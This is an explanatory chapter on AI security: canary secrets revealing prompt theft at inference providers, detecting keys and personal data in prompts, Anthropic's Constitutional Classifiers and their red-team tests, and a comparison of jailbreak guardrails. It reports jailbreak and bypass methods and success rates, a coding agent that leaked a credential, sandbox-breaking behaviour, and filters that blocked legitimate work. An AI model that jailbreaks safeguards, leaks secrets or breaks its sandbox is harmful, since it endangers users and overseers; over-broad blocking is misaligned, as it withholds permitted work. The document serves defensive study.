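One stolen key doesn't always show which company lost it. If a key travels through router A to provider P, the theft could have happened at either. But if keys sent to P through router B are also stolen, and keys sent through A to other providers aren't, P is the likelier source.

Dragos also mapped the routes its requests took. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, each request contained an image link that revealed the address of any system that fetched it. Slightly faulty requests helped too, because each router wrapped its own error message around the one from the next system. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which included a system it couldn't identify.

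Planting many bait secrets helped because a thief who steals a large number of secrets may try only a few. If a thief tries 1% of stolen keys at random, ten planted keys have about a 10% chance of exposing the theft, while 200 have an 87% chance.

### What happened to the bait

In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that they tried some of the keys within hours, and that the bait keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. The earliest of the three breaches dated from mid-July. None of the providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them.

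Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. That fits the evidence, but nobody has confirmed it.

Other leaks needed no break-in, because some sellers on an open marketplace for model access offered the lowest price, logged the requests they received and used what they found. KBY Technologies describes someone on a home connection in France who took passwords from two prompts and made each login attempt by hand. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, therefore goes too far in concluding that no person was involved when the secrets were tested.

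A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention". A fetched link is weaker evidence than a used key, since security software may open links automatically, and Dragos also recorded large American providers fetching links. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link to the provider, so somebody had kept the rest. A log containing only links would explain this as well as a stored copy of the full prompt, though KBY Technologies takes it as proof that the full prompt was stored.

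### What the bait can't reveal

The published accounts describe the targets only as "widely used AI services" and don't explain how Dragos chose them, so the three breached providers can't be used to estimate an industry-wide breach rate. Readers also can't tell which providers passed the test or how many prompts each one received.

Passing would not prove much, because a thief who reads prompts for trade secrets and ignores the keys leaves no trace in Dragos's logs. Three is therefore a minimum. Dragos believes that the attackers "almost certainly" copied real customers' requests too, because the providers processed them alongside the bait. This is very plausible, but the keys can only prove that the bait was stolen.

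### Why zero data retention didn't protect the prompts

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to routinely store prompts and replies after processing a request. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests had a ZDR setting. Moore explains that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

Suppose a provider handles a million prompts a day, and an intruder has access for one hour. If the provider stores prompts for 30 days, the intruder can take about 30 million. Under ZDR, the provider deletes each prompt after replying, so the intruder can take only the 42,000 or so that arrive during that hour. ZDR does not protect the customers who sent those prompts.

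Another incident shows the same weakness. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the software the company used to run models. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as one server processed them, including some in the company's confidential mode. Nothing published links this intrusion to the three that Dragos found.

Other leaks do come from stored data. Together AI, another provider, had collected samples of prompts for software testing. One of its AI coding agents published a credential that opened the private store, according to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that an outsider downloaded the samples and tested secrets found in them, including five decoys planted by security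 researchers. This suggests that the leak was one of those Dragos detected. Together AI's notice to customers, *Security event*, covers a subset of prompts sent in June and July. The leak could not have happened if the company had never stored the samples, so McDaniel is too dismissive in comparing ZDR guarantees to suggestions that providers could ignore.

A promise can also fail because different parts of a company treat the same prompt differently. The Chinese AI company MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that these included ZDR requests. MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that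 prompts or replies had otherwise reached third parties. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, nevertheless advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

OpenRouter, a large router, removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (providers' access points for particular models). Some of these actions were precautionary, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The company notified potentially affected customers, said the tests had shown no breach of its own systems, and is adapting Dragos's method for regular use. It also links to notices from the providers Novita and Phala. It hasn't named the providers it removed, so they may not be the three that Dragos found.

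A zero-data-retention (ZDR) setting binds only the company that receives the request, and every later company on the route can read the full prompt. OpenRouter's customers can restrict their requests to ZDR endpoints. Opting out of training gives weaker protection, because a provider can still keep the prompts. An operator can avoid outside companies by running a model on its own machines, but the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950. Dragos thinks running models locally makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

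### Recognising keys and card numbers

Operators can't inspect every computer that a prompt passes through, but they can check the prompt before it leaves their own computers. McDaniel recommends doing this on employees' laptops. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells a tool for this, but the advice is sound. An application that sends prompts from a server needs the same check on that server.

Keys need particular care because one key can expose far more data than the prompt itself contains. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, describes a credential that gave access to personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population.

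Many keys have a recognisable format. A long-term AWS access key ID, for instance, consists of the letters AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits. Four random capital letters or digits spell AKIA only once in about 1.7 million tries (36^4), so false alarms are rare. The secret itself is a separate 40-character string with no such prefix, but people usually paste the two together, so finding the ID helps to locate the secret.

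A scanner can also test whether a key still works. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, found 221,303 working credentials in public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Counting only working credentials excludes expired keys and examples copied from manuals, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many working credentials the scanner missed.

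Card numbers have no fixed prefix as distinctive as AKIA, but their last digit is a checksum. The Luhn test doubles every second digit, moving left from the second-to-last digit, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, including those it didn't double, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of ten.

Developers often use the number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing. The software doubles the 4 and seven of the 1s, and leaves the other eight 1s alone:

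8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30

The number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

One in ten random 16-digit strings passes the test. The test doesn't double the last digit, so whatever the first 15 digits contribute to the total, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes it a multiple of ten.

Suppose 50 out of 100,000 messages contain a card number and 500 contain some other 16-digit reference. A rule that only counts digits flags all 550, a precision of 9%. Adding the Luhn test raises the precision to about 50%, because it keeps the 50 card numbers and only about 50 of the other references, the one in ten that pass by chance. The appeal reference that GOV.UK Chat would wrongly flag as a card number, 4821093755661208, also passes, because its Luhn total is 70, a multiple of 10.

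The test can also make the software miss a card number. A number with one mistyped digit always fails the test, so the software lets it through with the other 15 digits exposed.

### Measuring randomness

Some keys have neither a known prefix nor a checksum, but they look more random than ordinary words. Software can measure this with the same entropy formula that semantic entropy uses, applied to characters instead of meanings. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits per character. In "password", the letter s makes up two of the eight characters and the other six letters appear once each, so the entropy is

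(2/8) × 2 + 6 × (1/8) × 3 = 2.75 bits.

The measure is useless on short strings. "Computer" has eight different letters and scores 3 bits, the maximum for eight characters, so a random password of that length can't score higher. The difference is clearer at 40 characters, where a random string drawn from 64 possible characters scores about 4.8 bits on average, while English words run together usually score below 4.

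Many harmless strings are also random, such as the identifiers that software gives to files and web sessions. A detector that flags every one of them will annoy programmers, who often paste such strings. It can reduce these false alarms by looking for nearby words such as "secret" or "token". An entropy check also misses real passwords such as "Liverpool1998", whose entropy is too low to trigger it.

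### Matching against protected records

An operator with a list of its customers can search prompts for the entries. The software usually stores a scrambled version of each entry, called a hash, and compares it with the hash of each possible match in the prompt. This can find an account number that follows no public format, but it can miss a record that the user writes differently, for example with the surname first, unless the software converts both versions to the same form.

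Short record numbers can match unrelated numbers by chance. If a clinic has 200,000 patients with six-digit record numbers, one in five random six-digit numbers belongs to a patient. With ten-digit record numbers, the proportion falls to one in 50,000. The clinic can solve the problem of chance matches by flagging a six-digit number only when the patient's surname or date of birth appears beside it.

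Simple hashes of short numbers also offer little protection if somebody steals the list, because a computer can hash all million possibilities almost instantly. The operator should include a secret key in the calculation and store that key separately from the list.

### Names and addresses in any language

A customer list doesn't include the neighbour whom a customer mentions in a complaint. To find names and addresses that appear on no list, operators use trained models that label each word as part of a name, an address or neither. The models use the surrounding text, so they can distinguish the name in "Ask Will about the boiler" from the verb in "Will the boiler last?"

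A model that detects sensitive data well in one language may not do so in another. Capital letters help to mark names in English, but German capitalises every noun, and Arabic and Chinese have no capitals. Chinese also doesn't put spaces between words, so the model first has to identify where a name ends. Polish changes the endings of names, so a letter for Nowak may be addressed to "Nowakowi". Identity numbers and address formats vary by country too.

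The Dragos study tested providers, not detectors, so it doesn't show how often such a model fails. An operator needs to test that separately, with many labelled messages in each language its customers use.

### Blocking, warning, deleting or replacing

When the check finds a working key, blocking the prompt is usually right, because a model rarely needs the key itself. A coding assistant can refer to a key by name while a separate program fetches the value. If somebody has already sent the key, the operator should revoke it.

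Warnings suit uncertain cases, such as a random-looking string that may be a file identifier. But someone has to read them, and nobody is watching an automated agent that runs overnight. Deleting the sensitive text doesn't require a person, but it may leave a sentence that the model can't process correctly.

The fourth option, reversible masking, replaces each sensitive item with a placeholder and puts the original back in the reply. Suppose an employee of an energy company types: "Write to Marta Kowalska, 12 Elm Road, Leeds. We charged her card 4111 1111 1111 1111 twice for £84. Her account is KX-20417." The software finds four items and stores this table on the company's own computers.

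| Original | Placeholder | How the software finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Kowalska | `NAME_1` | Customer list or trained model |
| 12 Elm Road, Leeds | `ADDRESS_1` | Trained model |
| 4111 1111 1111 1111 | `CARD_1` | 16 digits that pass the Luhn test |
| KX-20417 | `ACCOUNT_1` | Customer list |

The provider receives only: "Write to `NAME_1`, `ADDRESS_1`. We charged her card `CARD_1` twice for £84. Her account is `ACCOUNT_1`." The model replies: "Dear `NAME_1`, we charged your card `CARD_1` twice for £84 and will refund one payment." The company's software looks up the placeholders and produces: "Dear Marta Kowalska, we charged your card ending 1111 twice for £84 and will refund one payment." The software restores only the card's last four digits because the letter doesn't need the rest.

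This works well because the model can write the letter without knowing who Marta is. But it is less reliable than a detector's score might suggest, because one missed item is enough to expose her. If a detector finds 95% of items and its misses are independent, it fully masks only 81% of messages with four items (0.95^4).

False alarms also do damage. If the detector mistakes the month of May for a name, the model receives a prompt in which an engineer can visit "in `NAME_2`", and it can't determine whether that is before the customer's holiday.

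Even correct masking spoils the answer when the task depends on the hidden detail. If the employee asks whether Marta qualifies for a discount for people over 65, the software can replace her date of birth with "over 65", which is enough to answer the question and reveals much less. If the employee asks which depot is nearest, the town may be enough. But if the question is whether somebody has misspelled her surname, the prompt has to include the surname as written.

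Restoration can also fail. A letter in Polish might begin "Szanowna Pani Marto", with the name's ending changed, so putting "Marta" back makes the greeting ungrammatical. The model may also translate or alter a placeholder, so the software can't find it. A simple check for leftover or missing placeholders catches many of these errors before the customer sees them.

Some personal information remains even after perfect masking. A complaint from "`NAME_1`, the only vet in the village" still identifies the vet to anyone who knows the village.

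For anything that detection misses, Dragos recommends that developers plant their own bait secrets and treat any use of them as a security incident. This is an easy way to notice a thief who tries stolen keys, but it won't reveal one who only wants customers' addresses.

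## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: filtering questions and answers for dangerous content

Software can recognise an AWS key by its prefix and check a card number by its checksum, but instructions for making a nerve agent have no fixed form to search for, and they share most of their vocabulary with chemistry lessons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters Anthropic built for this problem, which are separate models that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks can overcome that training, so the filters give attackers a second obstacle.

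### From a written policy to a filter

The developers start with a document they call a constitution, which lists permitted and prohibited kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, the prohibited list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry and naming common medicines. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

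A language model then writes questions in every category, with harmless and harmful answers. The developers use a model without refusal training because Claude would decline much of this work, and a second model removes any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Contractors supply more harmless requests, so the developers don't need customers' conversations for this purpose. The developers then train the classifiers on all the labelled examples.

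The main advantage is that developers can respond quickly to a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples, without collecting and labelling thousands of real messages. Real requests for weapons instructions are also rare, so there may be few to collect.

The permitted list matters as much as the prohibited one. A classifier trained only on weapons questions and small talk might learn to treat any mention of a solvent as dangerous. Examples from school chemistry teach it to distinguish harmless chemistry questions from weapons questions. But it can learn only the distinctions that somebody wrote down or that the model writing the examples happened to make.

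### Stopping a reply partway

The first version has two classifiers. The input classifier checks the whole prompt before Claude answers. The output classifier checks the reply as Claude writes it, estimating after each token the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the reply. Users can therefore read the reply as it is written, whereas GOV.UK Chat checks the complete answer before showing it.

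Suppose one user tries to get instructions for a chemical weapon and another asks for a history of chemical warfare. These invented scores show the classifier's estimate after each part of the two replies.

| Part of the reply | Weapon instructions | History lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the software stops the instructions at part 4, after the user has read three parts, and lets the history lesson finish. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lets the user read part 4 as well. Lowering it to 0.3 stops the instructions one part earlier, but also cuts off the history lesson at part 3, where the text perhaps names a gas. A single score above the threshold ends the reply, even though the lesson's later scores are lower.

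Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers. They chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms below set limits on several collections of harmless requests.

### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic gave them ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions the method got the prototype to answer. A language model graded the answers against those of a model without safeguards, and an answer with at least half the detail counted as a success.

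The researchers estimate the total effort at about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports covered all ten questions. Nine covered more than six when the researchers required half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, but none covered more than five when they required the full detail. The best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so these counts probably overstate how much dangerous help the participants got.

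One reported attempt at first appeared to succeed completely because the surrounding software had a fault and kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply. As with Copilot's Sent Items folder, the program meant to enforce a decision failed to do so.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable. A filter that strict is bound to stop many attacks along with harmless requests.

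To measure what each layer contributed, the researchers tested a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no refusal training. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. On these prompts, the input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past Claude's refusal training, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. The starting figure is low, probably because participants had altered many questions so heavily that the answers were no longer harmful.

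### Whether partial success should count

The developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic set a universal jailbreak as the goal. He argued that even a method that worked on only some of the questions would reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues base their goal on what they think a non-expert would need. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. In a simple model, they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10).

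The argument is reasonable for a complete beginner, but weaker for a trained chemist who needs help with only one step. The chances of getting each answer may also not be independent, since a method that works on one question often works on similar ones. Anthropic's later tests partly address Willison's objection, because they also count any attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions.

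### With and without the classifiers

The researchers then built a cheaper and less strict version, aimed at chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 computer-generated jailbreak prompts that used techniques left out of the training examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts without classifiers and to 4.4%, or about 250 prompts, with them.

In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic says the increase wasn't statistically significant, so the true increase could have been close to zero or noticeably higher than 0.38 points. The increase was larger for harmless chemistry questions. The average over all users doesn't show this because most people never ask about chemistry, but a chemistry teacher may run into the filter every week. The classifiers also added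 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

If 4.4% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 50 attempts will probably get at least one harmful answer, but will also trigger the filter about 48 times.

### What the public demonstration revealed

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude, this time using eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day it announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges.

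Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

Two features of the demonstration made the attackers' job easier. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a live service it could have retrained them or investigated the most persistent users. But an attacker with more than a week and more at stake than $20,000 could try much harder. The prototype's clean record in the earlier test is therefore weak evidence of how a usable version holds up against determined attackers.

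### Reading the question and the answer together

Further tests showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, because a question and an answer can each look harmless alone. For example, "Keep it at 40 degrees for six hours" could be advice on making yoghurt or part of something dangerous, and a reader would need to see the question to know which.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply as Claude writes it, with the question as context. This needed 50% more computation than the old pair, so they then built two systems that needed less. Paid attackers tried to break all four systems. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model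 would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computation compared with the old pair | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

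The final system used by far the least compute and had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of producing one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

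The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original, based on the 0.38-point increase measured on 5,000 conversations in the first study. The drop is about 32% when measured against the newer paper's own version of the old pair of classifiers, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The exchange classifier and the third system both refused less traffic than the final one.

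Even so, 0.05% is only 500 in every million requests. Some of those may have been real attempts to get dangerous help, so the share of harmless requests the system blocks can't be much above 0.05% and may be lower.

### A cheap check before a costly one

The two newest systems save computation by running a cheap check on everything and a costly one only on exchanges that look suspicious. Suppose the first check costs 1 unit per exchange, the second costs 50, and the first passes on 2% of traffic. The average cost is

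1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units,

compared with 50 if the costly check examined everything. If the first check passed on 10%, the average would rise to 6 units.

The first check can have a high false-alarm rate, because a false alarm only sends a harmless exchange to the second check, and the user notices nothing unless that check flags it too. Misses are more serious, since the second check never receives exchanges that the first one let through. If the first check flags 98 of 100 dangerous exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system stops about 93. The developers should therefore set the first check to flag too much, even though the second check will then run more often.

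In the third system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. If the second classifier uses 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of that. The developers could save the most compute by making the first classifier more efficient.

They did this with a linear probe. While Claude reads and writes, it calculates many internal numbers for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds the results to get a score. Since Claude has to calculate the numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of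 exchanges to the next stage. The average computation was therefore about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

The probe must score replies before they are finished, and two replies may open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns dangerous. If every token counts equally in training, the probe learns to score the shared opening at about 50%, which would cause false alarms. The developers therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most suspicious, so that it could score the opening low and raise the score if the reply turned dangerous.

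They also averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd word couldn't get a whole reply blocked. In the invented history lesson, a single score of 0.42 exceeded the threshold of 0.3 and ended the reply. The average over any three consecutive parts never goes above 0.28, so averaging would let the reply continue. However, it would also delay stopping the weapon instructions from part 3 to part 4.

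When the probe passes an exchange to the second classifier, the final score gives the probe's result a weight of 55% and the classifier's 45%. Combining them works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic says the whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

### Biologists and security testers on the wrong side of the filter

For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic extended its classifiers from a narrow set of weapons questions to most of biology and chemistry, and to cybersecurity. The classifiers also screen for attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk. Anthropic feared that such a capable model could help well-funded attackers with research that looks ordinary, and doubted that the narrow filter was still enough.

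If a classifier flags an exchange, a less capable Claude model answers in Fable's place, and the software notifies the user. This makes false alarms less harmful, since a student with a harmless question still gets a decent answer. At launch, the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic acknowledged that some of these sessions would involve harmless requests, and said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

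External testers found no universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards in a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from accessing the model, and the company suspended it for everybody because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time.

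A reported bypass had prompted the order. Anthropic disputed how serious it was, arguing that much weaker models could produce the same results, according to UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. It still had to train a better classifier before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the bypass technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* warned that the fix might also produce more false alarms.

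Anthropic also faced criticism for a hidden safeguard that restricted work on developing advanced language models. It told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. The criticism was justified, because users who don't know that a filter has intervened may mistake a weakened answer for the model's best.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution with advice from outside experts, spelled out more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. The classifier still deliberately blocks the work of virologists, toxicologists and drug designers. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ that causes the disease,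 so the same request can come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme.

Security testers saw a similar change. With the next version, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The reduction came partly from a new policy that let people use the model to find software flaws. Requests for code to exploit those flaws, and for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), still went to an older model.

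The same announcement includes benchmark scores that roughly indicate how much the filters reduce performance for legitimate users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Most of the gap probably comes from tasks that a classifier rerouted to an older model.

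Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Relative reductions like these are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because after a 55% drop the filter could wrongly block one request in a thousand or one in twenty. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again directs people whose work is still blocked to apply for access to Mythos. This replaces a judgement about the text, which may be impossible to make, with a check on the person. It helps an established laboratory more than a student or an independent researcher, who may find it harder to prove who they are.

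A filter's measured detection rate applies only when the filter is running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, cites the company's August risk report that its bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months of conversations with its own contractors, about 133 million exchanges.

### Why a narrow danger suits this method

The classifiers work best when people can agree in advance on what to prohibit. Specialists can list the steps in making a chemical weapon, and few would disagree about whether a given recipe should be prohibited. Offensive speech is much harder to define. The same insult can be abuse from a stranger, a joke between friends or a quotation in a court report, and reasonable people disagree about many cases. A language model that writes training examples from a vague rule has to decide these cases itself, and the classifier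 then learns to treat its choices as correct.

How often a filter blocks harmless content also depends on how common similar harmless content is. Few ordinary conversations come close to discussing the production of nerve agents, so a strict filter for that topic affects few people. Rude jokes, angry complaints and political arguments are much more common, so a strict filter for offensive content would affect many more. Anthropic's own figures fit this pattern. Its narrow weapons filter refused 0.05% of requests, while the much broader filter on Fable 5 intervened in up to 5% of sessions. This hundredfold difference exaggerates the effect of scope, because a session can contain many requests and the two models have different users, but the broader scope surely accounts for much of it.

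Stopping a reply partway also protects better against some harms than others. A reader who has seen the first third of a weapon recipe still lacks the rest, but an insult harms the reader within a single sentence, and the classifier may need most of that sentence to recognise it.

Finally, a weapon could do so much harm that an operator can justify turning away some innocent chemists, but it would be hard to justify blocking a novelist's dialogue or a victim's account of abuse to prevent a rude reply.

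## How guardrails are compared: detection, false alarms, delay and cost

Anthropic tested its classifiers on its own models, with its own questions and its own definition of success, so an operator can't use the results to judge whether somebody else's filter would have done better. That comparison requires sending the same prompts to several guardrails and counting the same errors for each, as Wang, Ji and colleagues did in *SoK* (2025). They tested nine guardrails against jailbreaks, including two versions of some guardrails, for a total of 13.

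### When a guardrail acts and how it decides

Wang and colleagues first sorted the existing guardrails by six questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| When does it act? | Before the model receives the prompt, while the model is working, or after it has replied |
| How does it decide? | With fixed rules, a trained classifier or other statistical test, or a language model |
| How much does it examine at once? | Single words, a whole prompt or reply, or a whole conversation |
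| Does it alter the text? | No, or yes, to see whether a disguised request falls apart |
| Does it need the model's internal calculations? | Yes or no |
| Can it explain its verdict? | Yes or no |

GOV.UK Chat's personal-data filter runs before the model, uses fixed rules, doesn't change the text and can report which pattern matched. These properties also affect which guardrails an operator can use. Two of the nine guardrails tested, GradSafe and GradientCuff, need access to the model's internal calculations, so an operator who rents a closed model over the internet can't use them.

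The distinction between classifiers and language models is not always clear. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a language model trained only to filter text. Wang and colleagues group it with the language models, while other researchers call it a classifier.

### What the test measured

The three measures are security, efficiency and utility. Efficiency covers the delay and graphics-chip memory that a guardrail adds. Utility is measured by the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts.

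Two easily confused rates measure security. The pass rate is the share of attack prompts that the guardrail lets through. The attack success rate is the share of all attack prompts that get through and also draw a harmful answer from the model. If a guardrail lets through 40 of 100 attack prompts, and the model refuses 30 of those and gives harmful answers to the other 10, the pass rate is 40% and the attack success rate is 10%.

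The attacks came in nine sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts. The harmless prompts were 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 requests that only look harmful. The researchers protected two open models, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, both now several generations old. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so an answer that partly helped an attacker counted as a failed attack.

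The table shows averages over the nine sets for guardrails that check prompts, plus SmoothLLM, which also uses the replies. The pass rates are for the test with Llama 3.

| Guardrail | How it decides | Attacks it passed | Attacks that succeeded, Llama 3 | Attacks that succeeded, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24% | 62% |
| Perplexity Filter | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | 96% | 24% | 57% |
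| SmoothLLM | Alters the prompt, then searches the replies for keywords | 49% | 30% | 54% |
| Prompt Guard | Small trained classifier | 60% | 16% | 34% |
| Llama Guard | Language model | 70% | 23% | 51% |
| WildGuard | Language model | 35% | 14% | 18% |
| GuardReasoner | Language model that reasons before deciding | 28% | 13% | 16% |

(Wang and colleagues print 65% for Vicuna with no guardrail, but their nine results average 62%.)

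Prompt Guard let through 60% of attacks on both Llama 3 and Vicuna, but twice as many succeeded on Vicuna. Llama 3, unlike Vicuna, refused many of the prompts that Prompt Guard had let through. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect the model more than the guardrail, and an operator who switches models can't assume the rate will stay low.

### Where each kind of check did well and badly

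SmoothLLM is the only guardrail in the test that uses fixed rules. The test did not include a plain list of banned words or regular expressions. SmoothLLM needs no extra memory, and it cut the success rate of one set of attacks containing unreadable strings from 13% to 2%. On average, though, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded more often with SmoothLLM than without it.

That increase comes entirely from one set of multi-turn conversations, in which the success rate rose from 23% to 89%. Without that set, the average is 23% with SmoothLLM and 24% with no defence. A scoring error is possible, because on both models the success rate for that set exactly equals SmoothLLM's pass rate, as if every prompt it let through had succeeded.

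The Perplexity Filter shows how narrow a single statistical test can be. It flagged 38% of the prompts with unreadable strings in the Llama 3 test and 96% in the Vicuna test, but nothing in the other eight sets.

Prompt Guard, the small classifier, caught all 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online but missed all 315 harmful prompts written in Bengali. GuardReasoner, a language model, missed 0.9% of the shared prompts and 35% of the Bengali ones. A language model evidently handles text unlike its training examples better than a small classifier does, but its miss rate on such text is still high.

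No guardrail did well against an automated attacker that adapted over several turns. The attacker succeeded 91% of the time against unguarded Llama 3 and 92% of the time when GuardReasoner was added. This is only one of the nine attack sets, but it accounts for three-quarters of GuardReasoner's average attack success rate. Across the other eight, GuardReasoner reduced successful attacks from 15% to under 4%, so the average in the table greatly understates how well it did on most of the sets.

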